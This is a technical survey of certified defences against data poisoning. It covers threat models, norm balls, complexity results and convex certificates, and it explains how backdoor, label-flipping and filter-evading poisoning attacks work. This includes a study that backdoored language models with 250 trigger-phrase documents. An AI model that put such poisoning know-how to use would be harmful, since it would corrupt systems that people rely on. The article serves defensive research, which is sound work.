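# Worst-case norm-bounded data poisoning: threat models, certificates and their cost in accuracy

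## What norm-bounded poisoning is and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, so that ordinary training on them damages the model. In norm-bounded poisoning, the attacker may change only a limited number of examples and may move each of them only a limited distance. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within those limits can reduce the trained model's performance below a stated level.

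### Training, and three ways to corrupt it

Training starts from a set D of N examples. Each example has features x, such as the brightness of the pixels in an image, and a label y, the correct answer. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. A loss function L measures how badly the model does on one example, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss small.

The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The trainer picks starting parameters and then repeats one step many times: take a small batch B of examples, compute for each the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and move the parameters a little way against the average gradient:

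θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L(f(x, θₜ₋₁), y), summed over the examples in B.

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all N examples. M(D) stands for the parameters that the whole training procedure M produces from the set D.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall. In an early example, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to flag real messages. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to err whenever a test input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some training images and relabel them as a chosen class, so that the model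 assigns any image with the patch to that class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the features but not the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus software supplies the label.

NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it has happened. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter in their favour.

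The first defences targeted known attacks, and many of them filter unusual points out of the training set. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that none of the older attacks they tested got past five such filters. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, for example by placing poisoned points close together so that each had near neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness to an assumption behind such filters that poison lies far from clean data. Norm-bounded poison need not satisfy this assumption, since every altered point stays close to a genuine one.

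*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) describes an "arms race" between attacks and defences, in which even the latest defence is not guaranteed to stop the next attack. This is why researchers seek proofs. A proof covers every change within the stated limits, including those made by attacks that nobody has yet invented, but no change outside them.

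### Norms and norm balls

A norm turns the difference between two points into a single number. Suppose that an image has three pixels with brightness (100, 150, 200) and that an attacker changes it to (103, 150, 196). The difference is (3, 0, −4). Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that changed, which here gives 2. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
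- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate, here 4.

The norm ball of radius ε around a point contains every point within distance ε of it, measured in that norm. The altered image therefore lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but outside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. This mismatch grows with the number of features, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 4 stays within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 4 × √784 = 112.

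### The worst case as a maximisation problem

Let T(D) be the set of all training sets that the attacker could produce from D, given the limits on how many points may change and how far. Let J be a score for the attacker's success, such as the number of errors that the trained model makes on a test set. The worst case is then

maximise J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D).

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) and most related work start from the problem of maximising the attacker's objective J over all permitted attacks. A certificate is a proof that this maximum is at most b, so no permitted attack can push J above b. The three goals of poisoning differ only in J. For a targeted attack, J counts the chosen inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a backdoor attack, J also takes the maximum over changes to the test input, since the attacker may insert the trigger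 there.

The problem is well defined only if M produces one output for each training set. Training normally randomizes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so Sosnin and colleagues fix both. Their certificates hold only for that random seed.

Researchers often solve the problem for one test point at a time and report certified accuracy, the share of points whose correct prediction no D′ can change. This can understate the model's accuracy against an attacker who must choose one poisoned set for all test points. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test points correctly, and an attacker can spoil any one of ten predictions but cannot spoil two of them with the same poisoned set. The worst-case accuracy is 99%. The certified accuracy is 90% even if every individual proof is perfect, because the attacker can choose a different D′ for each test point. The 90% figure is the right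 one for an attacker who knows in advance which single test point matters.

### Why this is harder than certifying a finished model

In the better-known test-time attack, the model's parameters are fixed and the attacker alters one input within a norm ball. A poisoner alters many training points at once, and these changes affect every later training step.

Two steps of training show how a poisoned example affects later updates. Suppose a model has one parameter, f(x) = θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², starting value θ₀ = 0, learning rate 0.1 and batches of one example. The first example is x = 1, y = 1 and the second is x = 2, y = 2. Clean training gives θ₁ = 0.1 and then θ₂ = 0.46. If the attacker changes the first x from 1 to 1.1 and leaves the second example alone, the first step gives θ₁ = 0.11. Because the loss depends on the current parameter, the gradient on the unchanged second example is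 then −3.56 instead of −3.6, and training ends at θ₂ = 0.466. In a real run this happens thousands of times, and the algebra is harder because every step multiplies parameters by features, and both are now unknown.

Training on every training set the attacker could produce is infeasible. With 100 training points and at most five flipped labels, there are 79,375,496 possible sets. If the attacker can instead shift features by any amount up to ε, there are infinitely many.

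Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) write in *MIBP-Cert* that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Complexity theorists conjecture that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly harder than NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that one could solve in NP time if given instant answers to NP questions. A typical example is deciding whether some choice works against every reply.

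The reference leads to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023). Its theorem concerns whether a ReLU network, a standard kind of neural network built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(0, u), has parameters that keep its prediction the same for every test input in a norm ball around a given one. The theorem involves no training set or poisoner, so it is not about data poisoning.

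The result also does not carry over to the maximisation problem above. If training runs in polynomial time, with a fixed seed and fixed-precision numbers, one can quickly check whether a given poisoned set D′ works by retraining on it and looking at the prediction. Finding an attack is therefore in NP, and ruling attacks out is in the complementary class, coNP. A problem in NP cannot be Σ₂ᴾ-hard unless NP and Σ₂ᴾ are equal, which is conjectured to be false. Marro and Lombardi's results for test-time attacks on a fixed ReLU network involve the same two classes: finding an attack is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Poisoning is harder because the problem is larger, as it involves a whole training run instead of one evaluation of the network.

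*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a data poisoning problem is NP-complete. The attacker flips training labels and knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of features plus an offset. The problem is to decide whether fewer than κ flips allow some linear classifier to fit every label in the altered training set and also give a chosen test point the attacker's label. The proof translates a graph into a training set, with a point labelled −1 for each vertex and a point labelled +1 for each edge. The points are arranged so that the attacker succeeds only after flipping the label of at least one endpoint of each edge. Finding the fewest flips then amounts to finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, a classic NP-complete problem.

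The construction as printed works when the offset is zero. If the offset is free, a classifier with weights 9, 9, 9 and 0 and offset −10 fits the paper's three-vertex example and meets the attacker's goal with no flips. Adding κ training points at the origin with label +1 fixes this by forcing the offset to be non-negative.

Other papers argue that poisoning is hard because of how the problem is structured. When training means finding the exact minimum of the loss, poisoning is a bilevel problem, with the trainer's optimisation nested inside the attacker's. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) cites a 1985 proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a similar 1991 proof for a quadratic inner problem. These results apply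 to bilevel problems in general, and particular ones can be much easier.

### Sound and complete methods

Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation, so most researchers settle for an upper bound on it. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A method that computes a valid upper bound is sound but may be incomplete, because the bound can exceed the level to be certified even when the true maximum does not.

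Attacks give a lower bound on the same quantity. If the best known attack causes 6 errors on a test set and a sound method proves that no attack causes more than 11, the true worst case is between 6 and 11. If the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives the first sound and complete method for models trained by gradient descent. The experiments used linear models and at most 320 training points. On a synthetic set of 100 points, one hour of computing was enough to find the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, the method still gave a valid bound but did not prove that it was the true worst case.

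On the same tasks, the earlier incomplete methods produced a certified accuracy of 0%. Such a certificate is true but vacuous, and it is not evidence that a damaging attack exists. A low certified accuracy in a published result may reflect a fragile model or a loose bound, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

Papers differ in how they use "verification" and "certification". *Abstract Gradient Training* uses "verification" only for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are only sound. But the 2026 paper, from much the same group, has "exact certification" in its title.

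### Certified correct and certified stable

A certificate for a single test point x can guarantee that the prediction is stable, meaning that training on any D′ in T(D) gives the same prediction as training on D, or that it is correct, meaning that training on any such D′ gives the true label y. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) and Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, certify stability, while Lorenz and colleagues certify correctness. On a labelled test set, a prediction that is certified stable is also certified correct if it matches the true label when the model is trained on clean data.

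The share of predictions certified as stable can be much larger than the share certified as both stable and correct. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults and asked what would happen if some respondents had reported their mental health as one grade better than it was. They certified 91.5% of test predictions as stable but report a certified accuracy of 50.7%. These percentages fit a test set of 71 people, with 65 stable predictions, of which 36 are correct. The other 29 are proven to stay wrong under any of the permitted errors in the survey.

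*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) treats stability as a separate property from ordinary accuracy. Stability is also what a user can get in deployment, where new inputs arrive without labels and the training set may already be poisoned. It still helps in that case because the attacker's changes are reversible. If the attacker could turn D into D′ by moving n points a distance of at most ε, the same moves reversed turn D′ into D. So if a prediction is stable under such changes to the user's training set, clean data would have given the same prediction.

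A prediction can be certified as stable under poisoning and still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that answers "negative" whatever its training data. No attacker can change its predictions, but it is wrong on every positive case. The paper shows how to certify that predictions on unlabelled inputs are correct, even when an attacker may replace a fraction of the training set outright. The learner certifies a prediction only where all the rules that nearly fit the data agree. Unlike a stability guarantee, this one assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of rules fixed in advance. If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can certify a wrong prediction, but only on inputs where every low-error rule in the class is also wrong.

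## Writing down the adversary

Whoever produces a certificate must first define T(D), the set of training sets the attacker could produce. This takes several separate choices, and a guarantee that leaves one of them open is hard to check or use.

### Bounded changes and arbitrary substitutions

Two definitions of T(D) recur in work on models trained by gradient descent, and Sosnin and colleagues write out both in *Abstract Gradient Training*. The bounded set has the budget ⟨n, ε, p, ν, q⟩. The attacker picks a set I of at most n of the N training points and produces D′ subject to

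‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε (in the p-norm) and ‖y′ᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ν (in the q-norm) for each i in I,

with x′ᵢ = xᵢ and y′ᵢ = yᵢ for every other i. The substitution set has a single number in its budget, n. The attacker removes a set S of points and puts equally many points of any kind in their place:

D′ = (D ∖ S) ∪ S′, with |S| = |S′| ≤ n.

Setting ν = 0 in the bounded set gives clean-label poisoning, and setting ε = 0 gives label flipping. The substitution set with the same n contains both, since an adversary who can replace a point can also move or relabel it.

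Even arbitrary replacements need some limit, because one point with enormous feature values could move the parameters any distance. *Abstract Gradient Training* clips each coordinate of every example's gradient to [−κ, κ], so its certificate holds only for a model trained with the same clipping. Sosnin and colleagues' 2026 paper on exact certification instead confines the replacements to a bounded region. Where features have natural limits, as pixels do, that region can be the whole input space.

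A bound proved for one set of attacks also holds for every subset. A certificate against n arbitrary substitutions therefore covers clean-label attacks on n points, but its guarantee is the same whether the perturbation radius ε is 0.001 or 1. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* should be read in this sense when it states that certificates built only for joint changes to features and labels cannot certify against clean-label or label-flipping attacks "individually".

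### How many points may change

The attacker may control all the training points, a fixed number of them or a fixed fraction.

In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) let the attacker move every point. The defender then doesn't need to guess how much of the data is exposed, and the same set of allowed changes also describes measurement error that affects every reading. But letting every point move limits them to a small radius. Their main experiments use ε = 0.001 on a two-dimensional toy dataset and ε = 0.0001 on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and they suggest limiting the attacker to a subset of the data as one way to get stronger guarantees.

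The number of poisoned points, n, can be fixed when the attacker has limited access, such as twenty accounts on a site that supplies data. If the attacker controls a share of the source, a fraction of the training set is more suitable. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for example, describes a backdoor attacker who alters a fraction ρ of the N training points, chosen at random. A certificate with n = ρN covers both this attacker and one who picks the most damaging points.

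Whether the adversary's budget is a number of samples or a fraction of the dataset matters most for large datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

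Suppose a defender had certified these models against an attacker who controls 0.001% of the training tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this budget allows about 70 of them in the small model's training set and about 1,550 in the large one's. The certificate would rule out the 250-document attack on the large model but not on the small one.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. For general damage, the poisoned fraction of the training data seems to be the better measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed a power law, C·ρᵃ, where ρ is the poisoned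 fraction. Both C and a changed with model size and training time.

Anyone who states a poisoned fraction should also state what it is a fraction of, since the fraction can differ depending on whether it counts documents, tokens or labelled examples. Notation can also mislead. Halder and colleagues use ε for the poisoned share, as does the paper on graph neural networks, which are models for data linked in a network. In the latter paper, δ is the radius, and ε = 0.1 means that the attacker controls a tenth of the nodes.

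### Counting per batch or per dataset

Gradient descent trains on data in batches, so a certificate that follows training step by step is easiest to compute when the poison is limited per batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* lets the attacker alter up to n points in every batch independently. Sosnin and colleagues point out that when the limit applies to the whole dataset instead, the certificate covers only n altered points in total, because all of them might land in the same batch.

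If 10,000 training points are split into 100 batches of 100, a certificate for n = 5 per batch covers an attack on 500 points, provided that no batch contains more than five of them. An attack on just six points is not covered if they share a batch. The certificate therefore shouldn't be described as protection against 5% poisoned data unless something guarantees that no batch exceeds the limit of five.

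The same paper notes that random shuffling can provide a weaker assurance if the attacker does not know the order of the data. Suppose the attacker alters 100 of the 10,000 points and the trainer then shuffles them. Each batch receives one altered point on average, and the chance that any batch receives more than five is about 5%. The trainer can claim protection against 100 altered points with about 95% probability, instead of protection against five with certainty. Reshuffling before every epoch raises the chance of failure, since each new order could put more than five altered points in a batch.

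Putting all the poison in one batch is not necessarily the attacker's best strategy. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They suspect that the model has to take several separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

### Norms and radii

For images, the usual choice is a small ℓ∞ radius, which limits how much each pixel can change. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) scales all features to lie between 0 and 1 and justifies the bound on the grounds that the changes should be imperceptible. This makes sense if somebody looks at the images, but it is a weak reason for a small radius when nobody inspects the data, or when the data are rows in a table, where a shift of 0.03 has no visual meaning.

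A radius also needs a unit. A change of 8 on pixels that run from 0 to 255 equals a change of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. Many pipelines standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. If the trainer computes the mean and standard deviation from the training set, an attacker who changes features also changes these statistics, and the certificate must account for this. In one experiment on handwritten digits, *Abstract Gradient Training* compresses each image to 32 features with a method fitted to the data. This is safe because the attacker in that experiment can change only labels, whereas poisoned features would change the compression itself.

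Labels have their own norm. In regression, where y is a number, q = ∞ and ν is the largest permitted change in y. In classification, the usual choice is q = 0 and ν = 1, which allows any change of class if the label is stored as a single class number. Many programs instead store the label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Changing the class then alters two coordinates, so ν = 1 would allow no relabelling.

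For a vector v with d coordinates, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are related by

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If every feature changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. A certificate for that ℓ2 ball therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball. But a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball covers only the ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one feature.

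Some certifiers also convert between norms internally. *Abstract Gradient Training* accepts any p-norm, but its fast version replaces the ball with the ℓ∞ box of the same radius. This is sound because the box contains the ball, but the box can also include perturbations far larger than the attacker is allowed. With 3,072 features, the box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has corners at ℓ2 distance 55.4 from the center.

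Other certificates give the attacker one distance budget for the whole dataset. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, certify against every set of feature changes δ₁, δ₂, … for which

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) < R.

If an attacker moves 100 points by 0.1 each, the total change is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.0, so R must exceed 1.0 to cover the attack. In general, moving n points by ε each gives a total of √n · ε. An attacker could reach the same total of 1.0 by moving one point by 1.0 or 10,000 points by 0.01 each. Together, the two conversions give a dataset-wide change of about 17.4 for 100 colour images with every feature moved by 8/255.

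### Whether test inputs may change

A certificate can cover backdoor triggers by letting the test input vary too. *FullCert* gives the test input a separate radius ε′ and requires the right answer for every combination of permitted training set and test input. *Abstract Gradient Training* does much the same for backdoor attacks.

The resulting certified accuracy reflects both training-time poisoning and test-time perturbation. In an experiment on retinal scans in *Abstract Gradient Training*, a test-time radius of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50% with no poisoning (n = 0). Reporting the n = 0 figure next to the main result shows how much of the loss comes from poisoning.

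Weber and colleagues certify a weaker property, that a model trained on the poisoned features and one trained on the clean features make the same prediction on a given test input with its trigger already in place. If the trigger also fools the model trained on clean features, both predictions are wrong and the guarantee still holds. Both training sets carry the same labels, including any that the attacker has changed, so the certificate covers changes to the features but not to the labels.

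Voting ensembles, which train many models on separate parts of the data, rely on a similar assumption. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly that these ensembles protect against backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

### Points known to be clean

If the defender has checked some of the data, those points can stay fixed in every dataset in T(D). The paper on graph neural networks does this by splitting the nodes into a verified set and a set that the attacker may corrupt. Allowing fewer attacks makes a stronger guarantee possible, but the guarantee may not hold if the checking missed a corrupted point. The defender should list the verified points and say who checked them and how.

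Many certificates also assume some clean data without listing it in the budget. In the retinal-scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network on three of four classes of scan. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches in which half the scans came from the remaining class, and only those scans could be poisoned. *FullCert* reports its best results for models pretrained on 100 unperturbed samples. In both cases the certificate takes the starting weights as given, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model gets no guarantee about the data it was originally trained on.

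### What the adversary knows

Most deterministic certificates assume a white-box attacker, who knows the training data, the model's architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the order of the data. Attack papers often assume an attacker who knows less. The attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* has no access to the training procedure or the architecture, and the one in Gupta and colleagues' paper knows the type of model but not the loss function.

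These differences do not matter for a certificate that bounds the maximum damage over all of T(D). If no D′ in T(D) can push the damage above b, an ignorant attacker cannot do so either, even by luck. The same holds for an attacker who watches training and chooses each point along the way, as long as the points finally used form a dataset in T(D).

An attacker's ignorance helps the defender only if the proof uses it. The shuffling argument above does, because it fails against an attacker who can predict the order. A trainer who relies on that argument must keep the random seed secret until the data are fixed.

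### Fixed seed, fixed order, fixed settings

*Abstract Gradient Training* assumes that the hyperparameters and the random seed are fixed. Sosnin and colleagues say that their method could drop these assumptions, but that it would then need more computation and give looser bounds.

The choice of seed can greatly change certified accuracy. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues ran the *FullCert* method with several seeds on a toy dataset of two interleaved half circles. At ε = 0.01, certified accuracy averaged 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points. Each run's certificate is valid only for the model that run produced, so the average does not certify any model, and the deployed model must be the one from the certified run.

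Fixing the order means each poisoned point takes the same place in the same batch as the original. This assumption is natural when the attacker edits points in place. It fails if the pipeline sorts, filters or deduplicates data by content, because an edit can then move a point to another batch or cause it to be dropped.

A trainer can easily violate the assumption of fixed hyperparameters by accident. If the trainer tries ten learning rates on the data and keeps the best one, the choice depends on the data, so an attacker can influence it. An attacker can also influence when training stops if the trainer decides this using a validation set that the attacker could have altered. A certificate computed afterwards for the selected setting does not account for the attacker's influence on the selection.

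### Constraints that are not norm balls

Sometimes the defender knows more about the possible errors than a radius can express. Lorenz and colleagues allow T(D) to be any set that a system of linear, bilinear, logical and whole-number constraints can describe. Among their examples are:

- sparse changes, in which at most k features of a point differ from the original;
- monotone changes, in which a feature may rise but not fall: x′ᵢ[j] ≥ xᵢ[j];
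- class-conditional changes, in which points of one class c stay fixed: if yᵢ = c, then x′ᵢ = xᵢ.

A monotone constraint would fit an attacker who can add words to a message but cannot delete any.

They applied such constraints to the health survey of older adults. Some respondents had declined to answer questions about their mental health, so the perturbation set let each missing answer be any one of the valid options. The options are stored as 0s and 1s, and the constraint requires exactly one of them to be 1. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to change an answer would also contain impossible records, such as those with every option ticked or each option half ticked, and the bound would have to cover them. With the precise constraint, 98.6% of test predictions were certifiably stable, and certified accuracy was 56.3%, the same as the model's accuracy when they took the survey answers as recorded.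 Allowing for missing answers to all 14 questions lowered the share of stable predictions to 95.8% and certified accuracy to 53.5%.

With a one-sided constraint, it matters whether D is the clean data or the data that arrived, because monotone changes, unlike moves within a norm ball, are not reversible. If respondents exaggerate how well they feel, a reported 4 may be a true 3, while a true 4 may be reported as a 5. Lorenz and colleagues start from the reported answers and let each be the reported value or one grade worse, so their set contains the possible true datasets. A defender who starts from clean data and asks how exaggeration could change it would have to reverse the constraint.

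### When moving points is the wrong model

A norm ball fits when every poisoned record starts as a genuine one and something, such as human inspection or the precision of a sensor, limits how much an attacker can change it. The attack with 250 documents meets neither condition, because the attacker wrote new documents that had no originals to stay close to. The substitution set does not quite fit either, because it keeps N fixed by replacing an old point with each new one. Adding a document would instead push every later document back by one place and change all the batches after it.

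Norm bounds fit text poorly even when the attacker only edits existing documents. Inserting "not" adds a single word but can reverse a document's meaning, while replacing most of the words with synonyms may barely change it. Measuring distance between a language model's token embeddings does not help much, because training changes the embeddings. For text collected from the web, the defender also has no clean D to start from, because anyone can publish a page before the collection begins.

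Certificates for such cases usually drop the radius and count records. The common measure is the symmetric difference, the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns one dataset into the other. Replacing a record counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a voting ensemble and certifies at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against up to nine insertions or removals. This covers up to four replacements, so n = 4 in the substitution set.

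The threat model also needs a rule for counting duplicates. If D is a mathematical set, 250 copies of the same poisoned page count as one insertion. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) treats the training data as a multiset, in which every copy counts. This convention is safer for web data because copying a page takes an attacker almost no effort.

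Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend this approach to language models. Their attacker can change features and labels without any limit on distance, and the budget r bounds the symmetric difference. They report guarantees for an AI agent's calls to software tools when the attacker modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. Elsewhere they describe the budget as the number of training points that an adversary must corrupt. An edited document counts as two in the symmetric difference but as one under this description, so a reader should use the symmetric difference and halve r to find how many edits the certificate covers.

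### Why radius alone cannot rank certificates

The main certificates discussed here differ in almost every choice at once.

| Certificate | Points that may change | Size of each change | Test input | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues, *FullCert* | all | ε in ℓ∞, features only | may move by ε′ | certain, for one seed |
| Sosnin and colleagues, *Abstract Gradient Training* | n per batch | ε in the p-norm and ν in the q-norm, or arbitrary | fixed, or may move | certain, for one seed |
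| Weber and colleagues, *RAB* | any number | dataset-wide ℓ2 total below R, features only | same input for both models | holds with high probability, for an ensemble trained on noisy data |
| *Deep Partition Aggregation* | limited number of insertions and deletions | arbitrary | same input for both models | certain, for a voting ensemble |

A *FullCert* certificate and a *RAB* certificate can each cover attacks that the other does not, so neither is stronger. In a dataset of 10,000 images of 784 pixels each, an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.0001, the radius that *FullCert* uses for handwritten digits, makes a dataset-wide ℓ2 change of √(10,000 × 784) × 0.0001 = 0.28. A *RAB* certificate with R = 0.2 does not cover this attack, even though its radius is 2,000 times as large. It does cover an attacker who changes one pixel of one image by 0.1, which the *FullCert* radius excludes.

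Lorenz and colleagues concluded that *FullCert* could not be compared directly with BagFlip, an ensemble method by Zhang and colleagues that certifies against flipping a few features or labels. Each method did well under its own threat model, but neither guarantee applied under the other's. BagFlip also trains 1,000 models and certifies their combined prediction, with a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, while *FullCert* certifies a single ordinary model.

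One certificate is clearly stronger than another only if its perturbation set contains the other's and everything else matches: the data and their scaling, the training procedure, the property proved and the probability that the guarantee fails. For example, an ℓ2 certificate at radius 1.74 is stronger than an ℓ∞ certificate at radius 8/255 when both cover the same n colour images and the same training run. If the training procedures differ, the comparison must also include clean accuracy, because a stable model can still be too inaccurate to be useful.

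## Certifying models whose training is a convex problem

A certificate for a model trained by gradient descent must account for thousands of steps, each of which depends on the last, unless the training loss is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so every training run that converges reaches the lowest possible loss, whatever its starting parameters or order of examples. The certifier can therefore replace the whole run with a condition on the final parameters.

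Take again the model f(x) = θx with squared loss and the examples x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 2. At the minimum the gradient is zero. If the attacker changes the first feature to x₁, this condition gives

θ = (x₁ + 4) / (x₁² + 4).

For x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1, θ lies between 0.979 and 1.019. One equation gives the exact set of reachable parameters, and it does not depend on the learning rate, batch order or random seed.

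The training loss of an ordinary neural network is not convex, so the certificates below cover only linear classifiers, kernel machines, and networks so wide that they behave like kernel machines.

### Poison added near the class centres

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, used convexity to bound the damage from a whole family of attacks. Their attacker sees N clean points and adds ρN points. The defender discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), which is zero for points that lie well on the correct side of the boundary. A point survives the filter if it belongs to a feasible set F, defined by two tests:

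- sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y
- slab: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y

Here μ_y is the centre of the point's class and μ₋y is the centre of the other class. The sphere limits the point's distance from its class centre in any direction, and the slab limits that distance along the line between the two centres.

The quantity of interest is the worst test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with something easier to compute. They assume that the test loss is close to the average training loss on the clean points. They then add the loss on the poisoned points, which cannot lower the total because the hinge loss is never negative. They also assume that discarding clean outliers makes little difference, so the defender trains on all of D. This leaves

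M = max over P ⊂ F of min over θ of (1/N) · [loss on D + loss on P],

where P is the set of ρN poisoned points. The attacker moves first and the trainer replies.

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum lets the attacker choose after seeing the model. That can only help the attacker, so the new value is an upper bound on M. It is also much easier to compute. Once θ is fixed, the poisoned points no longer interact, and the best attack consists of ρN copies of the one feasible point with the highest loss:

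M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), with U(θ) = (1/N) · (loss on D) + ρ · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

Any θ gives a valid upper bound on M, and U is convex, so an algorithm can search for the lowest bound. At each step it finds the worst feasible point for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point together. The points it finds form an attack, and training on them gives a lower bound on M. The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its successive models do on average than the best single model chosen in hindsight. The average regret shrinks as the number of poisoned points grows.

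Two image datasets were hard to attack. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. With 30% poisoned data, the bound on the loss stayed below 0.1 for both. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the bound on the average loss also limits the error rate, to at most 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks tried caused more than 4% test error.

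The IMDB dataset of 25,000 reviews was much more vulnerable. Adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 12% to 23%. The centres of the positive and negative reviews lie close together, and most of the 89,527 word features are irrelevant to sentiment, so the attacker has many harmful points to choose from inside F. The upper bound was also much looser for text, partly because it allowed fractional word counts, which no real review could have.

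All these figures assume a filter that knows the true class centres. When the filter computed the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could rotate the slab by shifting them. With 30% poison, test error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The same three researchers later designed the attacks on outlier filters that Koh and colleagues describe.

This adversary differs from one that moves existing points in two ways. Its poisoned points must lie in a ball around a class centre, so they can be far from every genuine point. The clean points also all stay in the training set, and the bound relies on this. An attacker who moves n points removes the originals, so a low loss on the altered set D′ does not directly limit the loss on those originals. The bound covers average loss, not individual predictions, and it is not a strict proof because it uses two approximations. Steinhardt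 and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence at the design stage, since computing it requires clean data.

### A very wide network as a kernel machine

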